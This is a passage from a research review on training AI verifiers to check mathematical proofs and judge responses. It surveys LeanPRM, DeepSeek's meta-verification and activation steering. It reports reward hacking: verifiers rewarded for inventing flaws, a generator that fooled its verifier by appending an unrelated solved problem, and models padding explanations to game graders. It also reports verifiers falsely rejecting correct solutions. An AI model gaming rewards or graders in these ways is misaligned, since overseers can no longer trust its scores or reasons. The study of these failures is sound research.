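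The higher F1, however, came with lower accuracy on correct solutions. On the OlympiadBench problems, the first round of preference training raised R-PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions from 48.6% to 60.2% but lowered its accuracy on correct ones from 77.3% to 67.8%. The scalar scorer reached 35.7% on flawed solutions and 87.3% on correct ones. R-PRM therefore finds many more errors but wrongly rejects about a third of the correct solutions, compared with 13% for the scalar scorer. Each false rejection comes with a written argument that a person would have to read and refute.

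### Loops, extreme scores and verdicts that spread

Before fine-tuning, reasoning models often fail to reach a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues show one model checking a solution about the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + …))). It correctly rejects step 6 and derives √2, about 1.414. It then tries a numerical check, gets 2.414 (the value of the denominator), and starts to treat its derivation as possibly wrong. It redefines the variables and gets √2 again, but treats that result as possibly wrong too and never finishes. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones took 7,000 or 8,000.

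Much of ThinkPRM's training teaches models to finish with a usable verdict. On the OlympiadBench problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict in 51.4% of cases before training and 1.4% afterwards, and its F1 rose from 5.0 to 76.3. That increase is a poor measure of new mathematical skill. The 14-billion-parameter model is a better test because only 13.3% of its outputs were unusable before training. Its F1 rose from 72.8 to 87.3, though a different prompt with no training reached 77.7. QwQ-32B-Preview's unusable outputs increased from 7.9% to 15.1% after training, but its F1 still improved.

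Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, a known weakness of taking the score from a "yes" or "no" that follows a written check. A person therefore can't use the scores to decide which verdicts to recheck.

Researchers have also observed step label interference, in which a verifier that has marked one step as incorrect becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect too. This barely affects ProcessBench scores, because the benchmark counts only the first error. It matters more to someone reading the critique, because four objections in a row look like four pieces of evidence against a solution, when the last three may have followed from the first. If the first objection is wrong, the whole critique is misleading.

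In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately pass earlier verdicts on to the verifier. It sees each previous step tagged as correct or incorrect, along with the steps that follow the one it is judging. The later steps help when a solution takes a detour, because a step can look like a mistake until the solver uses it. In their analysis, showing the later steps cut the share of cases in which the verifier put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. Passing on the verdicts reduced the share in which it found the first error but then judged later steps inconsistently from 45.1% to 35.5%. This consistency helps only when the earlier verdicts are right, since a verifier that starts from a false objection can carry the mistake through the rest of the chain.

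### Labels from a proof checker

Researchers can't use completions to label the steps of a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) instead used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They asked a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, to prove a theorem and write each step in both ordinary prose and Lean's formal language. The model got no feedback from Lean, so any mistakes were its own.

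Lean then checked the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A formal step can fail because of bad syntax even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model call used the error message to separate mathematical errors from formal ones. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The verifier trained on it takes only the prose as input.

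Labels from a proof checker are exact only about the formal text. In an audit of 99 proofs from an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of the 52 proofs that Lean had passed and found no error in 20 of the 47 that had an error label. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the categories made up mostly of formal failures. But in each of the two largest categories they kept, Claude had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Claude may have missed errors, but "correct" labels still look far more reliable than "incorrect" ones, and a verifier trained on these labels may learn to object to sound steps.

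One example shows how a step's label can fail to match the written argument. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 23, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so the exponents in a number's factorization have one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 removes matching pairs until at most 512 numbers remain, which guarantees at least (n − 512)/2 pairs from n numbers. The written step is correct, but Lean rejected the formal version, so step 5 is labelled as the first error.

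Step 5 is sound as written in prose, because whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern. The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the pairs' products as if they were all different. Two pairs can have the same root, as 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 do. The formal version of step 5 listed the pairs by their roots, which is probably why the failure appeared there. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both flagged step 6 as the first error and were marked wrong, while a LeanPRM verifier flagged step 5 and was marked correct.

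To train the verifier, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the verifier rejects only step 6. It accepts all the correct steps and rejects half of the incorrect ones, so R_step is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The reward is 0.35 for the steps plus 0.3 for the verdict, or 0.65. Accepting every step would give a reward of 0, and rejecting every step would give only the 0.3 for the verdict. The reward depends only on the labels, so rejecting an incorrect step for a bad reason doesn't lower it.

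Researchers trained two verifiers from the same model, Qwen3-4B, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K, with the same number of training updates. On 200 held-out proofs from the researchers' own pipeline, the LeanPRM verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of cases, compared with 60.3% for the PRM800K verifier. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9, barely above the 74.3 that Qwen3-4B scored before verifier training, while the PRM800K verifier scored 83.0.

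Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that LeanPRM's and ProcessBench's labels define an error differently. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it makes the solution invalid. In a longer training run, the number of objections before ProcessBench's first error rose from 158 to 379, which fits this explanation, but nobody has checked whether those early objections were reasonable. PRM800K's solutions also resemble ProcessBench's more closely than LeanPRM's do. Either way, a verifier's ProcessBench score depends partly on whether it has learned the benchmark's definition of an error.

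### Specialised verifiers against general models

The ProcessBench scores below are all based on the position of the first error. Papers use different instructions and numbers of checks, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Verifier | Special training as a verifier | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar scorer, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 56.5 |
| StepWiser, 7 billion, best labels | Yes | 61.9 |
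| R-PRM, 7 billion, ten checks per step | Yes | 74.1 |
| GPRM, 14 billion | Yes | 75.8 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion, eight checks per step | Yes | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion, eight checks per step | Yes | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | Yes | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 84.9 |
| o1-mini (2024) | No | 87.9 |

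The best general models outperformed specialised verifiers from the start. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when the benchmark appeared, and none of the specialised verifiers covered here has matched it. It was also much less likely than R-PRM to reject correct solutions, with 95.6% accuracy on correct solutions to the OlympiadBench problems. Small open models have since caught up with the specialised verifiers of 2025. Qwen3-4B, with no training as a verifier, scores about the same as R-PRM does after three rounds of preference training.

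Special training still helps small models. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by almost nine points, putting it above GPT-5.6 Sol and within two points of the Claude models. A model of that size also costs far less to run over thousands of solutions.

ProcessBench is no longer very informative about the strongest models. The three Claude models score within half a point of one another, and all score below a much older model that was given different instructions. Differences over what counts as an error may now affect scores as much as mathematical ability does.

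The models' scores differ widely again on harder problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked each verifier whether proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of attempted olympiad proofs graded by human experts, were fully correct. They averaged accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, so guessing gets 50%. The four recent general models scored between 80.7% and 85.4%, the verifier trained on LeanPRM scored 66.4%, and the one trained on PRM800K scored 57.0%. The PRM800K verifier had come within two points of the Claude models on ProcessBench, but it accepted about 79% of these proofs when only 30% were correct.

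## Training a verifier to name real errors

LeanPRM's reward does not depend on the reasons a verifier gives. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the same problem in their own training method, and in *DeepSeekMath-V2* they tried to fix it by grading the critiques too. They needed a reliable verifier because its scores would serve as the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model later reached gold-medal scores in olympiad competitions.

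### Rewarding the score alone

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes a critique that lists the issues it finds, then gives the proof a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the reward is:

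R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 gets a reward of 0.5.

During training, the verifier writes several critiques of the same proof. The training algorithm then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose an attempted proof that the sum of any two odd numbers is even reads, "Write the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even." The proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers only pairs of equal numbers, and an expert scores it 0. One critique points out the repeated k and gives the proof 0. Another falsely says that 4k + 2 is sometimes odd and also gives it 0. Both critiques get the full reward of 1 because their scores match the expert's, so training encourages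 inventing a flaw as much as finding the real one.

With only three possible scores, a verifier can also get a high reward by guessing. If it gives every proof 0.5 and writes a vague critique about missing detail, its reward is always at least 0.5.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured this problem in a setting where a program can compute the true reasons for every decision. Their models cited features such as the user's role to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A reward that checked only the decision scored the less faithful of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance.

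Rewarding only the verdict can still produce a better verifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained proof verifiers this way, and their largest model's accuracy on their own test set rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. But some critiques that repeated phrases or ended abruptly happened to reach the right verdict. Training rewarded these critiques, so they became more common, and the model often broke down within about ten more training steps. Yang and colleagues added a second model that withholds the reward from garbled critiques. It doesn't reassess the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented flaw would still pass this check.

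### Grading the critique

Shao and colleagues' remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the flaws named in a critique exist and justify its score. Experts first graded critiques written by the initial verifier. Shao and colleagues then trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades from the problem, the proof and the critique. Its grade, R_meta, multiplies the verifier's reward:

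R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A critique gets a grade of 0 if all the flaws it names are unfounded and 0.5 if only some of them are. If they are all real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it expresses something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit the flaws it found. If the meta-verifier grades correctly, the rewards for the odd-number proof are:

| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
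|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the repeated k, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says 4k + 2 may be odd, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes both objections, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names the repeated k as a minor slip, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the loophole that the new reward closes. In the last row, the meta-verifier still gives a perfect grade to a critique that misses the error, because it is instructed to treat a critique that reports no flaws as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only R_score penalizes the oversight.

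This makes the verifier less likely to report minor errors when it is unsure of them. Suppose an otherwise correct proof has a small gap with probability p. The verifier gives the proof a score of 0.5 if it reports the gap and 1 if it doesn't. Not reporting the gap earns an average of 1 − p/2 under either reward. Reporting it used to earn (1 + p)/2 on average, because even a false objection got 0.5, but now it earns only p. Reporting was therefore the better choice when p exceeded 1/2, but now p has to exceed 2/3. Readers will see fewer false alarms, but also fewer doubtful objections that might have been worth checking.

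The meta-verifier has a similar loophole. It also writes an explanation before giving its grade, but its training reward depends only on the layout and on how close the grade is to the expert's. It can therefore be rewarded for rejecting an invented flaw even if it made up its reason. This does less harm because only the grade enters the verifier's reward, but readers can't assume that the meta-verifier's explanations are sound.

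### Better reasons with the same verdicts

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. This is the clearest difference so far between the two uses of a critique. The extra training may have been very useful to people who read critiques to find out what is wrong with a proof, but it did not help those who only want a score to choose between proofs.

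The average probably understates the change in critiques that name flaws, because critiques that report none usually get a 1 automatically. If half of the critiques reported no flaws and all of those got a 1, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. Shao and colleagues don't give the actual split. They also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so errors could have shifted from one kind to the other without changing the overall accuracy.

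A more serious weakness is that these grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to raise the grade without improving the critique. The meta-verifier was also trained on critiques by the initial verifier, so it may be less reliable on the different critiques the verifier wrote after further training. Experts could check this by grading critiques from before and after the extra training without knowing which were which, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

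Arunkumar and colleagues show that a grader's score can rise while the explanations it grades become less faithful. One of their graders checked whether the features a model cited were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Models with 4 billion parameters learned to cite nearly every feature. On held-out cases, the grader's score reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised faithfulness to 0.871.

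Some imperfect graders did not do such damage. When a language model identified which features an explanation cited and a program did the rest of the grading, training went about as well as with the exact reward. Identifying cited features is much easier than deciding whether a flaw in an olympiad proof is real. DeepSeek's verifier is also unlikely to fool the meta-verifier by padding its critiques with invented flaws, since those lower its grade, and is more likely to say too little.

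### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and expert scoring took longer. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verification step checks each critique that reports a flaw m times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. In all other cases, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to an expert.

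In a made-up example with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, five critiques find nothing wrong, one reports a minor omission and scores the proof 0.5, and two report a fatal error and score it 0. Each critique that reports a flaw gets five checks and is confirmed if at least three agree with it. If both critiques that scored the proof 0 are confirmed, the label is 0. If only one of them is confirmed, the proof gets no automatic label. If none of the three critiques that report flaws is confirmed, the label is 1.

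Repeated checks are good at removing random mistakes. If a single check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, a majority of five independent checks will confirm it only about 6% of the time. Generating more critiques also makes it more likely that at least one catches a subtle error. If each critique independently has a 10% chance of catching the error, the chance that they all miss it is 43% with eight critiques and about 0.1% with 64.

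These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If the verifier never recognizes a kind of error, a proof containing it is labeled 1 no matter how many critiques the verifier writes, and the next round of training teaches the verifier that such proofs are correct. Meta-verification can't catch the missed error, because it only checks flaws that a critique has already reported. The rule also doesn't require the k valid critiques to name the same flaw, so two different invented flaws could together produce a low label.

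This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two training rounds. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### Is checking a criticism easier than finding one?

Automatic labelling relies on the idea that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues state this and add that models need fewer examples to learn checking, but they present no measurements for either claim.

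Many objections do seem easier to check than to find. A reader can check the complaint about the repeated k by looking at one line, but finding the problem means questioning every line. Other objections are much harder to check. If a critique calls a lemma false without giving a counterexample, the reader may have to prove or disprove the lemma. Checking a critique that reports no errors means checking the whole proof, which DeepSeek's grading rules avoid by accepting every such critique.

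In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 university graduates answer multiple-choice questions either directly, after reading two other people's solutions, or after also reading two critiques of those solutions. Their accuracy on school-leaving mathematics questions was 66.3%, 82.5% and 90.6%, respectively.

Much of this improvement comes from seeing more people's work. When Wen and colleagues compared methods with about the same total effort, majority votes among direct answers reached 81.8% and votes among critiques reached 86.6%. Judging the critiques reached 90.6%, which is only about three more of the 64 questions than voting among them. On an English reading test, judging the critiques had essentially no advantage over voting among them (60.9% against 60.8%).

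The language models in the experiment mostly failed to improve on their first answers by criticizing them. Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong solution, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. These models are far weaker than today's, and the task was to answer a question rather than to decide whether a particular flaw was real. Even so, the experiment gives only modest support for the idea in people and almost none in models without special training.

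### ScalePRM: voting compared with a second opinion

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared the two ways of spending extra computation on labels, with steps rather than whole proofs. They used no correct answers. Qwen3-32B checked about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems, either once or with one of these additions:

- **Step-level voting:** The model writes 16 checks, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. The training set takes one randomly chosen check that agrees with the vote on every step.
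- **Meta-critique:** The model writes one check, criticizes it, and merges the two into a revised check.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate the resulting checks. They also trained versions that give a verdict for each step with no explanation. The ProcessBench F1 scores were:

| Source of the training checks | With written reasons | Step verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
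| One check | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Meta-critique | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| Vote on each step | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| One check, with the correct answer shown | 63.2 | 66.4 |

Voting did better than meta-critique, but it also used far more computation. A fairer test is to add a meta-critique after a vote on the final verdict. This lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7 for the verifier with written reasons and raised it from 66.6 to 66.9 for the other verifier. These results don't refute Shao and colleagues, because their meta-verifier had learned from expert grades and Qwen3-32B had not. Qwen3-32B also had to look for missed errors, which is harder than checking the ones already named.

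Showing the model the correct final answer helped less than voting. Rahman and colleagues found that the model tended to accept flawed steps when the chain's final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. They labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

These figures measure verdicts, not the reasons given for them. A check enters the training set because its verdicts match the vote, so it can still reject a wrong step for an invented reason. Written reasons lowered the F1 score in every row of the table, but they helped when the verifier's verdicts served as rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with the verifier that gave reasons, 44.1% with the verifier that gave none, and 43.9% with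 rewards based on the correct answers.

The generator also learned to fool the verifier. In early runs, it ended its solution with an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifier gave full marks for that problem. The reward rose to its maximum while accuracy on some benchmarks fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it. A verifier trained against a meta-verifier could learn similar tricks to fool the meta-verifier, and these would be harder to spot in a long critique of a proof.

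### Later rewards for the content of critiques

One way to avoid a grader that can be fooled is to use a program instead. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a verifier that checks whether an image matches its description. The verifier draws a box around the error, and the program measures how much that box overlaps with a reference box. On a benchmark of verdicts, one model's score rose from 0.650 to 0.661 with boxes, and to 0.662 when a language model graded written explanations instead. In a proof, the closest thing to a box is the number of the wrong step. A program can check that number too, but the explanation would remain ungraded.

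The same researchers object to multiplying the two rewards. In their setup, a wrong verdict makes the whole reward zero, so a verifier learns little about explaining errors until its verdicts are good. They found that multiplying the rewards barely improved verdict accuracy, while training the two skills as separate tasks worked much better. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's verifier didn't become more accurate.

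Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the link on purpose, because they worry that rewarding critiques with wrong verdicts would encourage reward hacking. Their verifier compares two responses from a chatbot. A second model, trained on human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique should cover. If a critique covers m points correctly, misses u and misstates e, its quality is:

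q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two points correctly, misses one and misstates one gets a score q of 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of q if the critique's verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues report that, on seven benchmarks, this training produces better verdicts than several other methods, including ones that reward agreement with human reasons.

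This formula has the opposite weakness to DeepSeek's. It penalizes a critique for leaving something out, but not for inventing a flaw unrelated to the listed points.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering both problems. Experts marked the errors in about 2,000 university-level proofs and separated fatal errors from those that are easy to repair. During training, a language model compared each of the verifier's critiques with the expert's analysis and rewarded the verifier according to how well the two matched. The reward still depends on a model's judgment, but when given the expert's analysis, this model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

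Kong and colleagues tested the verifier on 94 held-out proofs. It correctly rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts, a difference of fewer than five proofs. Accuracy on valid proofs was about the same. Later changes to the training data, mainly more expert-labelled proofs and more correct ones, improved the verdicts more than the critique reward had. The test didn't measure whether the critiques improved. The method also depends heavily on experts, who analysed about 2,000 of the training proofs and suggested corrections that guided the repair of about 1,200 more. Strong models then checked the repaired proofs. The method would therefore be hard to extend to proofs that no expert can check.

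## Right verdicts given for wrong reasons

A critique can mislead its reader even when the verdict is right. Its reasons may be false, or they may be true but have had no effect on the verdict. People who call generative verifiers interpretable tend to assume both that the reasons are true and that they explain how the model reached its verdict, but each assumption needs separate evidence.

A verifier checking the baker's solution, which calculates 72 − 40 = 28, might give a true reason that did not produce its verdict. For example, it might reject the solution because 7 looks like an unlikely answer, and identify the subtraction error only while writing the critique. A verifier might also give a false reason that did produce its verdict. It might misread the problem as saying that the baker sold 44 rolls, write that 72 − 44 = 28, and accept the step.

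An objection mainly needs to be true. A reader who redoes the subtraction gets 32 and doesn't need to know how the verifier found the error. But an approval such as "Step 2 is correct" gives the reader nothing to test except the step itself, so it is useful only if the model actually checked the step.

### Are the stated reasons true?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give the same reasons as people. It used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which experts chose the better response and explained why. The results therefore concern preferences between whole answers, not steps of reasoning.

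They had GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points and drop the vague ones. The model under test listed its five most important reasons and then gave its verdict. Another model matched those reasons to the expert's points, using each reason and each point at most once. It scored each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (a full match). The measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the model recovers:

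rationale consistency = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / hₖ

Here N is the number of response pairs, hₖ is the number of human points for pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total score any one-to-one matching gives. If an expert made four points and the model matches one fully and another halfway, the pair contributes 1.5/4, or 0.375. The one-to-one rule stops a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" from earning credit for several points.

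Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. The measure also distinguished between models with similar verdict accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 made three of these four points, including the one against B. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and clearly labelled options, and it took B's heading, "Under 100 Characters", as evidence that B respected the limit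 instead of counting the characters.

The same case shows that a model can agree with experts and may still be wrong. The user set a limit of 100 without specifying characters or words. Response A has only 65 words, so if the user meant words, it meets the limit and the objection about length is false. A model that pointed out the ambiguity would have received no credit for doing so.

The score also counts only the human points a model recovers, so an invented reason among the five does not lower it. Contradicting a human point lowers the score no more than overlooking it, whereas the reward that Li and colleagues use for training penalizes a contradiction more heavily. The 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would give the same reasons.

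Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to score reasons without any human explanation. They argue that a rationale can differ from the human one and still be valid, or resemble it and still rest on unsupported claims. Their method splits the rationale into individual claims and uses models to score three properties:

- **Soundness:** The responses support each factual claim, and each conclusion follows from the claims it rests on.
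- **Coverage:** The claims address the important differences between the responses. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support:** The verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets about 0.42, compared with 0.60 under a simple average. A rationale therefore scores low if its remarks are true but don't justify the verdict. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with these scores reached 76.2% and 52.0% on two preference benchmarks, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% for one trained only on verdicts. But models make all of these checks, so a false claim still passes if the checking model misses it. The decision-support check can establish that the verdict follows from the reasons, but not that the model reached the verdict because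 of them.

### What verdict-only training does to reasons

When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge with a reward for correct verdicts alone, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The trained model also made more vague complaints, such as "the code has a logical error", whereas the untrained model had more often pointed to the exact location of the error. The model learned to skip careful checking because it added little reward.

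They then multiplied the verdict reward by the average precision of the model's reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match an expert's appear earlier in the model's list. Suppose an expert made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons that match is 1 up to the first reason and 2/3 up to the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the expert's four points gives a score of (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, the score is (0.5 + 0.67)/4, or about 0.29.

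With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On creative writing, consistency reached only 25%, barely above where it started, so most of the improvement was limited to the kind of material used in training. Verdicts also became more accurate. The larger of two models averaged 84.6% on two preference benchmarks, compared with 80.3% after training on verdicts alone. By contrast, DeepSeek's meta-verification improved critiques without making verdicts more accurate.

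Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons an expert would give without using them to reach its verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model hides its real aims to get through training, and nothing in these results suggests that the verifiers do this.

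Right answers with wrong reasoning are much rarer when models solve mathematics problems than when they judge which of two responses is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the two tasks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026). When models chose the right response, their critiques were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On competition mathematics, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a guess is far more likely to be right when there are only two.

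The low rate applies to solving mathematics problems, so it should not reassure anyone about verifiers, which check solutions. Checking is more like judging preferences, in that a verifier that accepts or rejects a step also chooses between two answers. The first wrong step is harder to guess, but the baker's solution still allows only four answers: step 1, 2 or 3, or no error.

The rates for preferences are also rough. "Flawed" here means too different from the human critique, which covers both false reasons and true but trivial ones. A model made that comparison fairly well. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, but only 36 when it judged the critique alone. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 42 and 24. The sample is small, but it suggests that untrained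 models are unreliable at judging whether a reason is sound without a good one for comparison.

### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a model judge reasons in writing, its decision is already fixed by the time it reaches the verdict, which just copies the conclusion of the written reasoning. The verdict therefore can't reveal how the model decided. To find out whether the reasoning produced the conclusion, researchers have to examine the model before it starts writing.

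In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed that when Qwen3-8B, used as a step verifier, made mistaken checks, it often just repeated the solution's own working. In one problem, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. The verifier wrote "x + 69 − 25 = x + 44" and concluded that there was no error. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had leaned towards accepting the step before it began writing its critique.

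A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The verifier usually leaves a blank line before it turns to the next step of the solution, so Zhou and colleagues examined the hidden state at that blank line:

1. They took 500 flawed solutions with a known first error and had the verifier check each one 16 times.
2. They kept the solutions that the verifier had judged both ways, accepting every step in at least one check and naming the right step in at least one other.
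3. In those checks, they recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step.
4. They averaged the states that preceded correct rejections and subtracted the average of the states that preceded false acceptances. The difference is a direction, d, that points towards strictness.
5. While the verifier checked new solutions, they added a multiple of d to the hidden state h at every blank line and rescaled the result to its original length:

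h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

The number α sets how strong the push is. Every solution in the comparison had produced both outcomes, so the direction can't simply separate easy problems from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues used the same method on 500 correct solutions to build a second direction, towards leniency.

At the best settings, the push towards strictness reduced false acceptances on ProcessBench's competition problems by 33.3%, and the push towards leniency reduced false rejections there by 56.5%. Stronger pushes generally had larger effects. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36, about 61% of the way through the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 41 judges and found that editing the hidden state first reversed the verdict at a similar depth, a median of 58% of the way through.

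Zhou and colleagues showed that changing the hidden state changed the verdicts, which is stronger evidence than showing that the state predicts them. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that hidden states before the verdict predicted whether a judge would change its preference when two answers swapped places, but this doesn't establish that the judge used the information.

Pushing every check in the same direction fixes some mistakes and causes others. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore starts with a small classifier that uses the hidden states for the problem and solution to estimate whether the solution is correct, before the verifier writes anything. VerifySteer then pushes the verifier towards strictness if the solution looks wrong and towards leniency if it looks right, and does not steer uncertain cases. It also skips blank lines where the hidden state already points in the right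 direction.

The table gives results on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of solutions to recent competition problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. FARE-20B is a fine-tuned verifier, and Qwen3-8B is a general model.

| Verifier | Method | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B | One check | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B | Vote among eight checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
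| FARE-20B | VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | One check | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Vote among eight checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |

Voting across eight checks barely changed how often either verifier found the error. This could be because the verifier already leans toward a verdict before it starts writing, since all eight checks would then share that leaning. Eight critiques that approve the same step may therefore be little better than one. VerifySteer helped more, but both verifiers still missed the error in most flawed solutions.

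### Does an early leaning make the text idle?

Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the written critique has no effect on the verdict, although they describe the faulty checks as serving mainly to justify a verdict the verifier has already reached.

The verifier has read the whole solution and written about the earlier steps by the time it reaches the blank line. Its leaning toward a verdict may come from an error it has already detected. People also sense that a sum is wrong before they work out why, and working out why still matters.

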